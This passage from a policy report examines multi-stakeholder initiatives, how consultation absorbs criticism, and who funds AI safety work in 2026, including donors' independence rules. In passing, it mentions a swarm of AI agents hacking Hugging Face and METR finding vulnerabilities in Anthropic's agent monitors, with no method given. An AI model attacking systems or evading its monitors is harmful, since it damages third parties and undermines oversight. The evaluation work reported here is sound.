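The figure on participation is the most damaging, because nearly all the initiatives have civil society groups on their boards. MSI Integrity argues that these groups are poor substitutes for the farm workers or villagers whose lives the standards affect. The figures on sanctions and remedy are weaker evidence, since they measure how open the initiatives are. An initiative that keeps its cases confidential may still have expelled a company or won compensation for a worker.

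MSI Integrity concludes that such initiatives are good places for companies and their critics to learn, experiment and build trust. They can improve conduct while companies are willing to change, but can do little once that willingness ends. It therefore recommends that governments treat an initiative as a sign that a law is missing. It also blames the structure of corporations, which answer mainly to shareholders. Its second recommendation, which the first does not depend on, is that workers and communities own and govern businesses.

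### A reply from someone who built four of them

Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic published a reply, *Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast*, by Bennett Freeman. He led the talks behind a code on security at oil and mining sites, co-founded the Global Network Initiative, and sat on the early boards of the Fair Labor Association and a scheme for disclosing oil and mining revenues. He argues that the founders of these four bodies meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, never to replace them. In his view, they set a baseline that laws could build on.

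Freeman thinks the Fair Labor Association is weaker without trade unions on its board, and he faults the security code for poor transparency. He also admits that a direct effect is hard to demonstrate, especially when success means an abuse did not happen. But he points out that human rights groups inside these bodies can make companies account for what they have done, which they could not do from outside.

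Neither side is fully independent. Freeman is defending his own work, and the clinic's students and staff helped research, write and edit the study, according to the clinic's announcement, *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*. To its credit, the clinic published the reply.

The study compares the initiatives' rules with a list of good features. It does not compare certified factories or forests with similar uncertified ones, so it cannot show what would have happened without the initiatives. MSI Integrity acknowledges that documenting the effects of all 40 on the ground was well beyond its means. This matters because a scheme with poor rules can still produce results. The Alliance in Bangladesh gave unions no vote, yet its factories repaired about as many hazards as the Accord's did. Nor does the study establish that governments would have passed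 laws if the initiatives had not existed. Sixteen national plans refer to the initiatives, which suggests that officials took them seriously, but not that officials regulated less because of them.

The missing evidence still weakens the initiatives' own claims. Schemes that label products as fair should know something about the workers' lives, and most of the oldest schemes had not recently tried to measure that. The recommendation about law also holds even if we don't know what would have happened without the initiatives. Whether an initiative can replace a statute depends on whether it can compel an unwilling company, and its rules are good evidence of that.

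### How consultation absorbs criticism

MSI Integrity also describes how a group can lose influence after it joins, even if nobody acts in bad faith. A reform usually needs companies' votes, so the group softens its proposal to win them. The proposal then goes through committees and technical consultations, where companies can spare more staff, as in the Forest Stewardship Council. The old rule stays in force meanwhile, and the group may spend most of its time on procedure.

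Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe another mechanism, the "legibility trap", in which an institution decides in advance how it will record public input, for instance by counting meetings or sorting comments into themes. The institution records objections that fit its categories, but it leaves out the most fundamental ones, such as a demand not to use the system at all, or records them as one preference among many.

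Suppose a developer invites comments on a chatbot for teenagers through a form with boxes for wording, accessibility and technical accuracy. The form has no box for a parents' group to object to offering the product to children at all, so the company can truthfully report that it answered every comment it received without addressing that objection.

Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents about three uses of AI and surveillance technology by American public bodies. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county said it had sought the community's input at six meetings, but the people named in its evaluation were mostly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. The families the algorithm scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. In Detroit, residents spent years opposing police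 use of facial recognition, but the city council extended the contract in 2020. A later ordinance required public hearings on new surveillance tools but let the police define the emergencies that would exempt them.

Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve a surveillance tool only after considering the advice of a citizens' privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this result:

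- The law established a power to refuse before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- Officials had to report every year.

Even so, the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents the commission requested. The power to refuse is also limited, because the council has to consider the commission's advice but does not have to follow it.

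Pandey and Saxena chose their three American cases for their differences, so the cases cannot show how common the pattern is. Official documents also contain only what officials wrote down, which may differ from what persuaded them. The analogy between public agencies and AI companies is imperfect because agencies have duties to citizens that companies do not. It probably understates the problem, since a company faces even less pressure to explain why it ignored a comment. The chamber veto in the Forest Stewardship Council meets the first condition, though companies have a veto too.

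### Who pays for AI safety work in 2026

A group with a binding vote still needs money to pay its representative. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders of AI safety work and estimates their giving. Manifund, which runs a grants platform, is on the list itself. The six largest funders are below.

| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Source of the money |
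|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Its own funds; it does not seek donations |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
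| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |

The 13 funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient supplies more than half. The OpenAI Foundation, the only one of the six whose money comes from a stake in a leading AI developer, supplies about a seventh. By 1 November it had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience, so outsiders could not check whether any had gone to OpenAI's critics.

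The looser ties are harder to measure. Facebook is now Meta, which develops AI models itself. Moskovitz, Tallinn, the organisation now called Macroscopic and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whose foundation is also on the list, all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Most of the money therefore passes through funders with some past or present link to a frontier developer. This does not mean most of it came from AI shares, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were rich before Anthropic existed.

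AI companies give less directly. The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million and seems to be winding down. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the fund among its main supporters. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that the group does not spend it on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises pro-safety campaign groups for using a type of non-profit that can keep its donors' names private. The same question about funding arises when a company recruits supporters for its own proposal, as with the $10 million that OpenAI pledged in California.

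Manifund's list does not cover groups whose main concern is discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. Some of these groups refuse corporate funding, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies and has operated independently since 2022. The funders on Manifund's list give far larger grants for work on catastrophic risks than for these concerns. This may influence policy more than any condition attached to a grant, because an official who consults the best-staffed organisations will hear more about biological weapons than about biased hiring software.

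### The fortunes still to come

Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which would let many of their staff and early investors turn paper wealth into donations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimates in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the two companies could account for about $400 billion in philanthropic assets, roughly half of it held by the OpenAI Foundation. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $40 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that rich people have usually given away 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, donors would give $6 billion.

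Either sum would be several times what safety groups receive now, though most of it would go to other causes. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. A group that persuaded legislators to restrict Anthropic might lower the value of the shares that would fund its next grant, and its director can notice this without any donor making a threat.

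*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), makes a related argument about Anthropic's employees. Because they share information, friends, financial advisers and an interest in the company's success, their donations may converge on causes that suit it, even if nobody coordinates them. The post also raises the objection that employees of drug companies often donate to the industry's critics. It rightly treats its claim as a prediction that future grants will test.

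Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He and Reich disagree about how much justification a large donor owes the public. Reich regards big philanthropy as an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny, while Berger sees it as ordinary giving on a larger scale, especially useful for people whom markets and elections neglect. Reich's view implies that a regulator weighing a civil society group's advice is entitled to know who pays for it.

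### Rules that groups set for themselves

Some organisations have adopted limits on the money they take. The limits differ a good deal.

| Organisation | What it rules out | What it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees | Free use of companies' models |
| Astralis Foundation | Money from major AI companies, their employees, governments and political parties active in AI policy | Other donors, none of whom dominates |
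| Coefficient Giving | By default, keeping shares in the AI companies it invests in | Gifts from other large donors |
| FAR.AI | Contracts that would restrict its comments on public models | Confidential contracts to test unreleased ones |
| Epoch AI | Advocacy on AI policy | Paid work for AI companies, and AI shares |

The evaluator METR applies its funding rule to AI companies' staff as well as to the companies, which matters more as the staff become rich. In an undated post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser policy under which METR could take donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding. Outsiders can trust the stricter rule more easily because they do not have to work out who counts as senior.

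Coefficient's rule addresses a different conflict. When it invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it does not profit from policies it has paid others to promote. The rule does not restrict what its donors hold.

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, relies mainly on disclosure. Its *Support Us* page names every donor of $70,000 or more and lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before taking such work, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in chip and AI companies, reasoning that the gains would help when its work mattered most.

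The list also shows dependence on a single funder. Coefficient has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the total from listed donations with stated amounts. A group that refuses all money from AI companies can still rely on one funder so heavily that it would close if it lost that funder's approval.

### Has the money silenced anyone?

The best defence of this funding is the work it has paid for. In Smith's interview, Berger says that Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, would not exist without philanthropy. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI asked to analyse the breach. This shows that donors have funded expertise that companies need, but it is weaker evidence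 of independence, because OpenAI chose the investigator.

METR is a stronger example. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A group trying to please Anthropic would probably have published less.

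The Center for AI Safety, which organised the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, received $5.16 million in 2022 from Coefficient, then named Open Philanthropy, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The grant is four years old, so it is weak evidence of the Center's present income, but the donor's links with Anthropic evidently did not secure the Center's lasting loyalty. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost an investor in AI companies money. He has also promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage inspections of frontier developers.

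These cases show that money tied to AI companies does not always silence its recipients. They don't show how often it does, because there is no public record of the reports that groups decided not to write.

Funders that are not AI companies sometimes base decisions on what people say publicly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The company that runs its grant rounds has also said it does not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The same policy covers calls for violence, which a funder may reasonably refuse to support, but "inflame" could also describe an effective campaign.

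The funding also creates personal ties. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than 80% of the alumni of MATS, a research training programme, now work full-time in AI safety and security, and that they account for a meaningful share of safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. A critic may therefore have trained with the company employee who responds to her and the official who judges between them. These ties help them understand one another, but also make it harder to accuse a friend's employer of lying.

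Evaluators that refuse companies' money still depend on them for access. METR needs free use of companies' models for its research, and its test of Anthropic's monitoring required Anthropic's cooperation. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for future tests has a reason to soften its criticism, whoever funds it. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, and METR earns a small part of its income advising the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.
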